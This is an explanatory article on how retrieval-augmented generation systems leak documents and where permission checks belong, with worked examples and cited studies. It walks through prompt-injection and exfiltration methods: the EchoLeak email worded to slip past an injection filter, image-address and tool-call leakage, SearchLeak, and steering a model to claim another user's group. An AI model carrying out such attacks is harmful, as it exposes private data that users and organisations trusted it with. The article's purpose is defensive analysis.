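# Document leakage and back-end trust boundaries in retrieval-augmented generation

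## How a retrieval-augmented system stores and moves documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives the best matches to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Companies use RAG so that staff can ask about manuals, contracts and internal memos that were not in the model's training data.

An attacker can target the language model or the back end, which consists of the search code, the document store, and the interfaces between them. How many documents the attacker can get from each depends on where the text is at each moment and which part of the system has permission to fetch it.

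The example throughout is a small company with a collection of 10,000 chunks. A chunk is a passage cut from a document, and is the unit that the system stores and searches. All staff may read 6,000 of the chunks, only engineering may read another 3,000, and only human resources (HR) may read the last 1,000. An engineer may therefore read 9,000 chunks and an HR officer 7,000. Each search returns 5 chunks.

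### From file to answer

Suppose an HR officer files a memo on next year's salary review. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides what happens next into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. A program cleans a document's text, cuts it into chunks and sends each chunk to an embedding service, whose model turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Amazon's Titan V2 model produces up to 1,024 numbers per text. The program then writes the embeddings to a vector database, which can find the stored embeddings nearest to any given one.

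It writes text as well as numbers. AWS's *Prerequisites for using a vector store you created for a knowledge base*, which documents Amazon's hosted RAG product, tells customers to create one field for the embedding, one for the chunk's raw text, and others for metadata, which the system needs to trace a chunk to its source. So the memo now exists in readable form both as a file and as eight rows in a database.

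The two copies can have separate access permissions. *Mind the Boundary* (2026) reports that on Google Cloud, retrieved snippets and the original files can require different permission settings. An administrator who restricts access to the HR folder may therefore leave access to the eight rows unchanged.

Retrieval starts when someone types a question, such as how much money the company has set aside for raises. The embedding service turns the question into an embedding too, and the database returns the top-k chunks, meaning the k chunks whose embeddings are closest to it (here, k is 5). The system then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: standing instructions, the conversation so far, the question and the five chunks. The model writes its answer from that context and from what it learned in training.

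Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, put this path into notation, as part of what they believe to be the first formal threat model for RAG. The collection is $D$, the retriever $R$ and the language model $G$. For a question $q$,

$$R(q, D) = D_q, \qquad y = G(q, D_q),$$

where $D_q$ is the set of top-k documents and $y$ the answer. The search has two inputs, the question and the collection, and the identity of the person asking is neither of them. If an engineer asks about raises, the memo's chunks lie as close to her question as they would to the same question from HR, and a plain similarity search returns them to both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about deployed systems, and adds that other people wrote the documents for other purposes. Some further piece of code has to bring the user's identity in.

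### What each component holds

A separate program retrieves documents for the model. In Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, this program, called the orchestrator, queries the data store and sends the model a finished prompt containing the retrieved chunks. Microsoft also describes a now-deprecated variant in which the model provider's own service retrieves the chunks, but the model still has no connection to the store and receives them in the prompt. Some newer designs let a model choose which searches or other functions to call. This gives an attacker who steers the model more options, but a separate program still carries out each call.

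The model does not keep the memo either, because answering a question does not change its weights, the numbers set during training. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as storing knowledge separately from those weights, which is why an operator can update the system by refreshing the index, without retraining anything.

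The exception is a company that trains a model on its documents. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen texts, can put parts of those texts into the weights. In a sample security plan for a fictional retailer, Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model could reveal sensitive training data to users regardless of their access rights. Bodea and colleagues raise a similar concern about embedding models trained on proprietary documents. The example company has not trained either kind of model on its documents.

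The retrieval service holds the wide permissions. It is the server code that receives a query, searches the document store and returns chunks. AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives sample policies for the identity such a service runs under. They let it list and read every file in the source bucket, call the embedding model, and use the vector collection's full API. An identity that belongs to a program is called a service account, and its rights are the same whether an engineer or an HR officer is typing. AWS advises customers to include only the necessary permissions, but a service that answers everyone's questions needs access to all 10,000 chunks.

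How long text stays with an outside provider depends on the contract. Under OpenAI's published terms, for example, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the need to prevent harm requires it. The same period applies to calls to its embedding service. One of its interfaces for generating answers also stores response data for at least 30 days by default. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content left out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer opts in.

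The embedding provider deserves more attention than it usually gets. Indexing sends all 10,000 chunks to the embedding service, while answering a question sends five to the language model. A company that carefully vets its chat model provider but chooses an embedding service on price has vetted the provider that receives less of its text, at least on the first day.

The table shows the example company's whole system, assuming that the company rents both models and uses OpenAI's default periods for them. The credentials follow the AWS and Microsoft designs.

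| Component | Text it holds | For how long | Credentials it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | Every chunk, once, at indexing; every question | The length of a call; up to 30 days in the provider's logs | None for the collection; other programs send it text |
| Vector database | All 10,000 chunks, as embeddings and plain text, with metadata | Until someone deletes them | None for other parts; it checks the credentials of its callers |
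| Retrieval service | The question and the 5 chunks found; often a history of requests | Seconds for the chunks; as long as the operator chooses for the history | A service account that can read every source file and every chunk; the user's token, if the application passes it on |
| Language model | The context of one answer, including 5 chunks | The length of a call; up to 24 hours in an encrypted cache; up to 30 days or more in the provider's stored data | None in the basic design |
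| User interface | Questions and answers, including any passages quoted | As long as the conversation history lasts | The user's own sign-in |

The request history in the third row is an ordinary feature, and the orchestrator maintains one in Microsoft's reference design for hosting language models, but it also creates another copy of the text. Bodea and colleagues find five places where text can leak: the source dataset, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the answer and the user's prompt. Logs, conversation histories and caches can also preserve an answer for someone else to find later. For example, the figure for next year's raises may remain in an HR officer's chat history after the memo is deleted. Researchers have focused on the embeddings, and in the 72 papers Bodea and colleagues found no proposal for protecting the chunk text stored beside them, although that plain text is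 easier to read.

### Who may read what

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what that person may read. Authorization for documents is usually based on an access control list (ACL), which records the users or groups that may open a given document. The salary memo's ACL lists only the HR group.

In Microsoft's design, the user signs in through an identity provider, the company's login service. The application then passes the question and the user's authorization token to the orchestrator. The token has to be passed along the whole chain because the code that accesses the data must identify the user to apply an ACL. Microsoft recommends putting a gatekeeper interface in front of the storage and letting no other code query the databases directly. The gatekeeper picks the right store, removes what the user may not see, and logs what it released. Keeping the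 access rules in one place also makes them easier to test than spreading them over several programs.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests must be checked because they are passing between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. A familiar example is the line between a user's browser and a company's server. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws another around the vector database. An attacker with access to the database can turn its embeddings back into most of the original text, so, in the paper's words, "whoever reads it reads the corpus". Early releases of several vector databases had no authentication at all. Microsoft's plan for the fictional retailer requires every service inside the company's own boundary to authenticate each incoming request, including those from the same network.

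The language model needs a boundary around it as well. Redmond Magazine's *Best Practices for Securing AI Systems* (2024), which summarizes guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises developers to keep authentication and authorization outside the model and to assume that attackers can always manipulate it. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, presents a paper it wrote with its German counterpart that recommends limiting the access rights of LLM-based systems. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported the paper's warning against blindly trusting a system that an attacker may have compromised.

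This rules out letting the search return any document and relying on an instruction that tells the model to keep HR matters from engineers. Once the memo's chunks are in the engineer's context, the figure stays hidden from her only if the model follows that instruction, which it may not do every time.

### What "compromising the model" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four situations, and an attacker gains different things in each.

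Someone who steals the model's weights gets a working copy of the model, including whatever it retained from training. The theft doesn't expose the example company's 10,000 chunks, because the company never trained the model on them.

In direct prompt injection, or jailbreaking, a user types text that makes the model disregard its instructions. The attacker has an account and works within the context of his own conversation, so the result depends on what the search added to it.

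In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document. The attacker needs a way to get text into something the system will index, but may not need an account on the chat system. The instructions have no effect until another person's question retrieves the chunk that contains them. They then share a context with the other chunks retrieved for that person, who may well work in HR.

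Finally, the provider that runs the model may read the queries and retrieved context sent to it, even without a breach. Palanisamy and colleagues count this exposure among the ordinary drawbacks of hosting RAG centrally. An intruder at the provider, or a dishonest employee with enough access, could read the same traffic. The provider sees only a few chunks at a time, but it sees them for every user, and the company's division between engineering and HR does not limit what it sees.

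Arzanipour and colleagues instead sort attackers by their access to the system and their prior knowledge of its data. A black-box attacker can only ask questions and read answers, while a white-box attacker has access to the system's internals. A normal attacker starts with no knowledge of the data, while an informed one already knows part of the training data or the collection. Together, these distinctions give four types, from the "unaware observer" (black-box, normal) to the "aware insider" (white-box, informed).

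They then define three attacks:

- Membership inference is a guessing game. A referee flips a fair coin to pick a document from inside or outside the collection, and the attacker, given the document, a question and the system's answer, guesses which it was. The system is private if no feasible attacker beats even odds by more than a negligible margin.
- Leakage occurs when some sensitive text $s$ from the collection appears in the answer, written $s \subseteq y$.
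- Poisoning succeeds when the attacker adds documents to the collection and the search returns at least one of them for a question he has chosen.

These definitions are useful for attacks through the chat window but poorly suited to attacks on the back end. Leakage is defined as happening only in an answer $y$, so copying the vector database would not count as leakage, even though the thief would have every chunk the company has. The white-box category groups the language model's parameters with the document embeddings, although an attacker may be able to recover most of the company's text from the embeddings and gets none of it from the parameters. The notation also has no symbol for a user's rights, so it cannot express the difference between an engineer reading an engineering chunk and an engineer reading the salary memo.

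In the example company, what an attacker gains depends largely on what she can already read. An engineer is authorized to read 9,000 of the 10,000 chunks, so an attack gains her at most the 1,000 that belong to HR, and perhaps a faster way to copy the rest. An outsider starts with access to none. Each position, whether in front of the model, inside it or somewhere in the back end, should be assessed by which of the 10,000 chunks an attacker can obtain from there.

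## What an attacker who controls the language model can reach

Suppose an attacker controls everything the example company's language model writes. The model has no password for the document store, so the attacker cannot open it directly. He can take the text already in the context and whatever other programs fetch in response to the model's output.

Each search puts at most $k$ chunks into the context, and the account that runs the search must have the right to read them. Call the set of chunks open to that account $A$. An attacker who sees the results of $n$ searches gets at most

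$$\min(k \cdot n,\ |A|)$$

different chunks. In the example company $k$ is 5. The other two numbers depend on whether the model can start searches and on whose rights the searches use.

The formula leaves out text that reached the context some other way. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a conference talk drawing on dozens of systems that NVIDIA's security staff had helped test, advises developers to keep API keys and other secrets away from the model. If a developer has put the database key in the system prompt, an attacker can read the key and, if the database is reachable over the network, access it directly without going through the model.

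### Three ways to run the search

In the simplest design, the application searches once, using the user's own words and access rights, and then calls the model once. The search finishes before the model runs, so an attacker who controls the model cannot change what the search returns. For example, when an engineer who may read 9,000 chunks asks a question, the search adds 5 of them to the model's context. The attacker can repeat, distort or omit those 5 chunks, but cannot get any others until she asks another question.

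If the engineer is the attacker, she gains no documents that she couldn't already open. Harang put jailbreaking under the heading "Still not a security issue", though he added "Unless you really squint hard".

Having the model rewrite follow-up questions before the search can undo this design, because the model then writes the search query. A developer may do this because a follow-up such as "and for contractors?" makes a poor query until it is rewritten as a full question.

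Other systems let the model search repeatedly. In the loop Harang describes, the model picks a tool and its parameters, receives the result, and repeats this until it calls a tool that ends the loop. An attacker who steers the model chooses the search terms and the number of searches, up to any cap the application sets. With a cap of 10, one hijacked question yields at most 50 chunks. Reading all 9,000 of the engineer's chunks would take at least 1,800 searches, and probably many more, since similar searches return overlapping results.

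The choice of search terms probably matters more than the number of searches. The salary memo occupies eight chunks, so two well-aimed searches could retrieve all of it if they run with an HR officer's rights. With a fixed search, the attacker has to wait until someone in HR asks about salaries.

The ceiling of 9,000 also depends on the model being unable to set the user's identity. If the search function takes the search terms and the user's group as parameters, and the model fills in both, an attacker can make the model enter "HR" as the group when the user is an engineer. In the design that AWS recommends on its security blog, the application itself makes the authorization decision and passes the identity controls to the vector database.

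In the third design, the search runs under the retrieval service's own account, which can read all 10,000 chunks. An engineer who asks about raises gets part of the salary memo without attacking anything. Controlling the model helps her only if the company relies on the model to withhold those chunks.

The table assumes 5 chunks per search and, where the model writes the searches, a cap of 10 per question.

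| Who writes the search | Whose rights it uses | Most chunks from one question | Ceiling over many questions | Fewest searches to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Engineer's | 5 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Model | Engineer's | 50 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Model | HR officer's | 50 | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| Application | Service account's | 5 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Model | Service account's | 50 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

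An engineer attacking through her own account gains nothing if searches run with her own rights, but she can reach the 1,000 HR chunks if they run with the service account's rights. Letting the model write the searches only lets her reach them faster.

### The confused deputy

The problem with the service account predates the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

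Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted the compiler to record usage statistics too, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

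Hardy explained that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority and its own license, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct until Tymshare granted the license. Hardy also considered having the compiler check for the names of sensitive files, but someone would have had to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared in the directory.

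A retrieval service that searches through a service account is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts for the engineer who asked the question, but it also has the company's permission to read everything. When her question matches the salary memo, the database checks whether the *service* may read the memo, finds that it may, and returns the chunks. This can happen even when the access control list is accurate and the check works as designed. Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem.

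The engineer's attack is easier than the one by Tymshare's customer, who had to find out the billing file's name. She only has to ask about the salary memo's subject, because similarity search finds the document for her. Her attack is also harder to notice, because reading the memo leaves it unchanged, whereas the customer destroyed the billing file by overwriting it.

Tymshare responded with a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file. Passing the user's token along with the search has much the same effect. Okta, which sells identity software, says in *How to Secure RAG Workflows* that the retriever should act with authority delegated by the user, not only with its own system credentials. It calls basing access decisions on those credentials a common architectural failure.

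Hardy disliked Tymshare's repair. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen logical operators. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler. The nearest equivalent in a RAG system would be to give each search a handle that opens only the engineer's 9,000 chunks, instead of the full index and a filter.

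Either repair deals with the retrieval service, but the language model can be a confused deputy too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. (SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.) Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give instructions priority, but the NCSC regards these as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

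Passing on the user's token does not help here. If a planted document steers the model while an HR officer is using it, the model's searches run with the officer's rights but serve whoever wrote the document. Every permission check correctly passes, because the officer is allowed to read the memo.

### Planted instructions, and a way out for the text

Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and tool call results as possible carriers for planted instructions. The attacker can hide the text from people by making it white on a white background or using characters that don't display, but a plain text file also works.

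Harang counts anyone who can get content into a prompt as an attacker, and warns that RAG greatly increases the number of such people. In one case from his talk, the attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with the victim. At the example company, anyone who can file a document for all staff could try a similar attack on HR.

Once in the collection, planted text must still meet two conditions to affect an answer, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review based on 152 papers. It must be close enough to the victim's question to be among the top-k chunks, and once in the context it must override what the model would otherwise have written. The review describes these conditions for planted false answers, but they also apply to planted instructions. To reach an HR officer, the attacker's chunk has to rank among the best 5 of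 the 7,000 she is allowed to read.

An attacker who works through another person's session, such as an HR officer's, still needs a way to get the retrieved text out, because the answer appears on that person's screen. This applies to an engineer in the same office as much as to a stranger abroad. Only an attacker who asks the questions himself can read the answers directly.

Willison (2025) used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a route by which data can leave. A system that lacks at least one of the three is safe from this kind of theft, although the attacker can still corrupt its answers.

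In the basic design the model has no network connection, so an attacker usually gets stolen text out through the user's browser. Microsoft describes an answer that contains an image whose web address includes the stolen text. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the address, including the text, to the attacker's server. A link works the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

If the model can call tools, it may be able to write the text somewhere public. Even a tool that transmits no text can leak information if the attacker can observe whether the model calls it, since each opportunity to call the tool gives him one bit. For example, a pay raise between 0 and 12.7 percent, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, has 128 possible values, so seven bits would be enough to send it.

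### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Researchers have demonstrated the whole sequence against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organization's mail, files and chats.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Labs attacked Copilot with a single email from outside the organization. The team wrote the email to match a range of ordinary workplace topics, so that more questions would retrieve it. It stayed in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something the email appeared to cover. The email's instructions then had the model pick out the most sensitive information in the context and put it in the address of an image.

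"Zero-click" means the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack still required her to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

Microsoft had a defense against each step: a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a list of the sites from which the browser could load images. The researchers found a gap in each. They got past the instruction filter by wording the email as advice to its human recipient. Such wording is hard to flag from the text alone, because much office email tells its reader what to do.

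The attacker could take only what was in the context of the employee's session. Ravia lists the chat history, the material Copilot had fetched on the employee's behalf to answer the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organization. The attack he describes read one employee's context at a time and altered no stored documents, so he overstates its effect when he writes of a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity.

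Microsoft received the vulnerability report in January 2025 and finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft published its advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers did not need to install anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Ravia says that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also records no exploitation outside the laboratory.

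A year later, the data security company Varonis published a second attack, *SearchLeak* (2026), in which the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained text meant as a search query, but Copilot's enterprise search treated it as instructions. The attacker could therefore tell Copilot what to look for, whereas the EchoLeak email could expose only what the employee's own question brought up. The results again left through an image address. The browser requested the image before Microsoft's filter finished, and another Microsoft service, which the browser was allowed to contact, relayed the request to the attacker.

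Varonis says the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access", including to mail, calendars and shared files. In the formula, $A$ is everything the victim may read, and the attacker chooses the search. The published demonstration extracted only the subject line of one email, but even that is a real loss because a subject line can contain a login code.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 4, 2026) rates the flaw critical and reports that the company has fully mitigated it. The flaw's severity score is 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. Microsoft's entry states that an attack requires user action and lists the flaw as not exploited.

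Neither case involved a reported theft. The assurances come from Microsoft and the people who found the flaws. A customer would struggle to check them because in both attacks the victim's browser sent the stolen text to a Microsoft address.

### The companies that run the models

The application sends retrieved text to the language model, so an intruder at the company that hosts the model can read it without planting a document or finding a way to get the text out. Together, questions from engineers and HR can expose any chunk in the collection to the intruder.

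How much of the collection the attacker sees depends on how long he has access and on what the provider keeps. If the company's staff ask 200 questions a day, the provider receives up to 1,000 chunks daily. A 30-day log could contain 30,000 chunks, three times as many as the collection holds. Many would be repeats, and some documents would never appear because nobody asked about them.

Harang gives an example of how easily people overlook what a model's logs can expose. Someone keeps private notes on job candidates on a work laptop and builds a small RAG application to summarize them, using a model in the cloud. The summaries come out well, but the model's logs now hold them along with long verbatim excerpts from the notes. Harang prefers a contract that rules out logging prompts and responses. He also asks whether the people who can read a company's own logs are also allowed to read the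 documents in them. If not, an engineer who maintains the logging system could read excerpts from HR's documents there.

If the model writes its own searches, an intruder who can alter its output at the provider can make it request the salary memo the next time someone in HR asks a question. The application will then send him the results as context for the model's next step. If the search uses a service account, he can do this when any employee asks a question.

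The embedding provider, by contrast, receives all 10,000 chunks at indexing, and after that only the questions and any new or edited documents. An intruder who gains access a year later may find very little, unless the company changes its embedding model. The company would then have to send every chunk again, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. User permissions don't limit what the provider receives at indexing, because there is no user yet. The company can avoid exposing this data to an outside provider by running the embedding model on its own machines.

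### Whether permissions in the back end are enough

Many security engineers treat the model as an untrusted client of the back end. On this view, developers should assume that an attacker writes the model's output and make sure that the back end is safe anyway. AWS holds that language models are not built to decide who may see which data. It also warns customers not to rely on guardrails, the filters that screen prompts and answers, for data security, because they do not take the user's identity into account. Harang advises developers never to let the model have data that it must not leak.

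The example company's numbers support this for an attacker who is also the user. With searches under her own rights, an engineer who takes complete control of the model obtains no chunk that she couldn't already read. (Those 9,000 chunks do include anything that a colleague has shared too widely by mistake.)

The opposing argument is that permissions can do nothing more once the text is in the context. A permission check that lets the HR officer read the memo doesn't determine whether a sentence from it may appear in an image address that her browser is about to request. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both support this argument. In each attack, the victim was allowed to read what the attacker took, so the attacker didn't have to defeat a permission check on the documents.

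Microsoft tells developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that limit the damage. Its own products use both probabilistic defenses, such as filters for injected text, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The deterministic defenses include blocking a known route for data exfiltration and preventing Copilot from summarizing files with certain sensitivity labels. Where neither kind is sufficient, Microsoft has the user approve the action. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

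The guarantee covers only known routes. In July 2025, after EchoLeak, Microsoft wrote that when it fixes such a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the general class. Eleven months later, Varonis published a route of the same general kind through a different Microsoft service.

It may still be possible to control text once it has entered the context. Information-flow control, an established technique in computer security, labels data and has a separate program block any action that would send labeled data to the wrong place. Microsoft researchers have built FIDES, which applies the technique to AI agents. Such a system could let the HR officer read the memo but refuse to load an image if a model that had seen the memo wrote the image's address. In 2025, Microsoft was still presenting FIDES as research, alongside the defenses it already used.

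The first view is stronger on what to build first. Searching with the user's rights keeps all 1,000 HR chunks from an attacking engineer, and in the Copilot cases it limited the potential loss to what one employee could read. But it does not stop an outsider from taking everything that employee can read, and an HR officer can read 7,000 chunks, including all the ones the company most wants to protect.

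Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The example company could follow this advice and still keep its assistant by leaving the 1,000 HR chunks out of any assistant that also reads email from outside the company.

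## Enforcing permissions at the retrieval step

Because a similarity search takes no account of who is asking, the operator has to make permission a second condition of the search. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, give the rule as a formula. For a user $u$, a question $q$ and a collection $D$, a secure search returns

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \land\ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\},$$

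where $\theta$ is the lowest relevance the system accepts and $P$ is the access policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for each user and document.

Many companies set the policy through roles, such as engineering or HR, because they have far fewer roles than employees. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, define what a user may read as everything that at least one of her roles may read:

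$$acc(u) = \bigcup_{r \in \text{roles}(u)} docs(r).$$

At the example company, someone with both the engineering role and the HR role could read all 10,000 chunks.

The first formula uses a relevance threshold, so the system can test relevance and permission in either order and get the same result. The order matters for the example company because its search returns only the top 5 chunks. Neither order shows the engineer anything from HR, but if the system picks the five best chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have none left to answer her with. If it removes the forbidden chunks first, it still returns the five best of the rest.

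### Four places for the check

A developer can ask the model to apply the policy, or put the check in the client, the retrieval service or the database. The client is the program that calls the AI service on the user's behalf, and it may run on the user's machine.

| Place of the check | What reaches the model's context | What an attacker has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Every relevant chunk, permitted or not | The model's obedience |
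| Client | Permitted chunks, if the client runs the check | A program that may be on the attacker's own computer |
| Retrieval service | Permitted chunks | The company's server |
| Database | Permitted chunks | The database, or whatever tells it who is asking |

Instructing the model to withhold forbidden text is a weak protection because the search has already put that text into the context. A check in the client happens earlier, but it is also weak because an engineer who can modify the client, or write her own, can leave the check out.

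A check in the retrieval service runs on a machine the company controls, but the service has to identify the user. Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat describe how OGX, an open-source framework formerly called Llama Stack, does this. Each request carries the user's token. The server turns the identity claims in the token into attributes, such as roles, teams and projects, and compares them with the attributes of whatever the user wants to read. It refuses access unless a rule allows it. OGX enforces these rules when the request arrives, when it looks up which document store to use, and when it reads from storage, where it builds the search filter from the user's attributes.

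The filter's values come from the token, so neither an engineer who types that she works in HR nor a model that an attacker has steered can change them. (An attacker who can alter the filter expression itself is a different problem, familiar from web applications.)

Row-level security in the database guards against mistakes in the service. In PostgreSQL and SQL Server, an administrator can attach an access rule to a table, and the database applies it to ordinary users' queries even if a programmer forgets to add a permission filter to a new search function. In the version Zhong and colleagues describe, the database checks one table that links users to roles and another that links roles to records.

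The database still needs the user's identity. If each employee connects under their own database account, the database can identify the user itself. If the retrieval service connects under a single account and supplies the user's identity, the permission check is only as reliable as the identity supplied. The check would catch a forgotten filter, but it wouldn't stop an intruder in the service from posing as the head of HR.

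All four also depend on the permission record, and the copy that the search consults may be out of date.

### How well models apply access rules

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model has to apply the access policy. They used text-to-SQL systems, in which a model turns a question into a database query, because a program can check whether the user was entitled to the answer. They took 233 databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD, and gave each four roles, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. The model received the question, the database's structure, the user's identity and the access policy, and had to write the query or refuse.

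Their main score is F1 on refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.797 on Spider and 0.701 on BIRD, where the databases are larger and the policies longer. Calling the model again to check the finished query against the policy raised the scores to 0.877 and 0.852. Mistral-7B, a small model that the researchers trained on access decisions from Spider, scored 0.933 on new Spider questions but only 0.663 on BIRD.

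Longer policies made the models less accurate. For the two-step check on BIRD, Klisura and colleagues report that wrongly permitted queries rose from 5.5 percent with short policies, averaging 2,700 characters, to 33.0 percent with long ones, averaging 22,700. The 33.0 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the same table's 97.4 percent refusal rate for forbidden requests under long policies. If the refusal rate is right, most of the errors must have been refusals of legitimate requests, and the 33.0 percent figure is mislabeled. Either way, about a third of the check's decisions seem to have been wrong.

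The models were small or already dated when the study appeared, and current ones would probably do better. But the questions were ordinary, and nobody was trying to trick the model. Some failures were also ones an access check should never produce. For example, Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the query anyway.

Klisura and colleagues graded the models against the correct decision for each question, which a conventional program had already computed. The program had an advantage because it started from the correct query, while the models had to work out what the question required. Checking access to documents doesn't require interpreting the question, because the service only has to compare the user's groups with the groups on the chunk's access list.

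*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) compared model-based and static permission filters, using 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons* as documents and character classes such as wizard and cleric as user roles. The best model-based filter, which screened both questions and answers, decided 85 percent of 389 test queries correctly. A static filter, which compared the user's role with a label on the document, decided 91 percent correctly with the same model writing the answers.

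The gap looks small partly because 261 of the 389 queries called for a refusal, so a program that refused everything would have scored 67 percent. The static filter's errors had little to do with permissions. Some occurred because the search missed the right document, and others because the model answered from its training data, which included the spell. The example company's salary memo would not be in that data, so the static filter would probably do better there.

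The argument for model-based filters is that labels take a lot of work to maintain and are often wrong. Lorenzo and colleagues wanted an administrator to be able to define a role in plain language and change it without relabeling the collection. Such a filter could help find documents whose labels look wrong, but one that gets one decision in seven wrong is a poor choice as the only protection for the salary memo.

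*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case where permitted and forbidden facts sit in the same passage. The method adjusts the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces each word, according to the user's permission level. On a medical dataset with four roles, each with four permission levels, the paper reports that between 0.0 and 2.5 percent of answers disclosed restricted information.

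That rate is low for accidental disclosure but high for an attacker who can keep asking. If each attempt independently had a 2.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would more likely than not succeed within 28 attempts. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an API does not normally have. Sun and colleagues present the method as a complement to controls on the data, which seems the right use for it. A company could first run an ordinary permission check to remove chunks the user may not read at all, then apply the method to those the user may read in part.

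### The Red Hat study

Arceo and Narsing tested permission checks in OGX with three invented tenants: finance, engineering and legal. A tenant is a customer or department whose data the operator must keep separate from other tenants' data on the same system. Each tenant had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in topics between tenants. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write answers and an OpenAI model to produce the embeddings.

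They varied whether the client or the server ran the model's search loop (the orchestration) and whether the search applied a permission check. For each of the four combinations, they ran 300 questions from users about their own tenant's documents and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. They also ran 90 prompt injection probes, which tried to override instructions, impersonate another role, exploit a supposed debugging mode or manipulate the context. A cross-tenant probe counted as a leak if the search returned any chunk the user had no right to read.

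| Who runs the loop | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Mean time per authorized query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) | 4.2 s |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.9 s |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) | 7.6 s |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.9 s |

As expected, an unfiltered search will usually find engineering documents when a finance user asks for them. The figure is still useful because it shows that unfiltered searches in a shared collection leak almost every time someone asks about another tenant's material, and that asking takes no skill.

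The injection probes leaked less often than the plain questions. Arceo and Narsing explain that the probes retrieved other tenants' documents through normal relevance-based search. The commands in the probes apparently did not increase leakage, and may have made the text a worse search query. The zero leakage in the checked configurations therefore shows that a user cannot bypass a filter by rewording her message if the filter does not read it. It tells us little about instructions planted in a document. This study would not have counted EchoLeak as a leak, since the victim had the right permissions.

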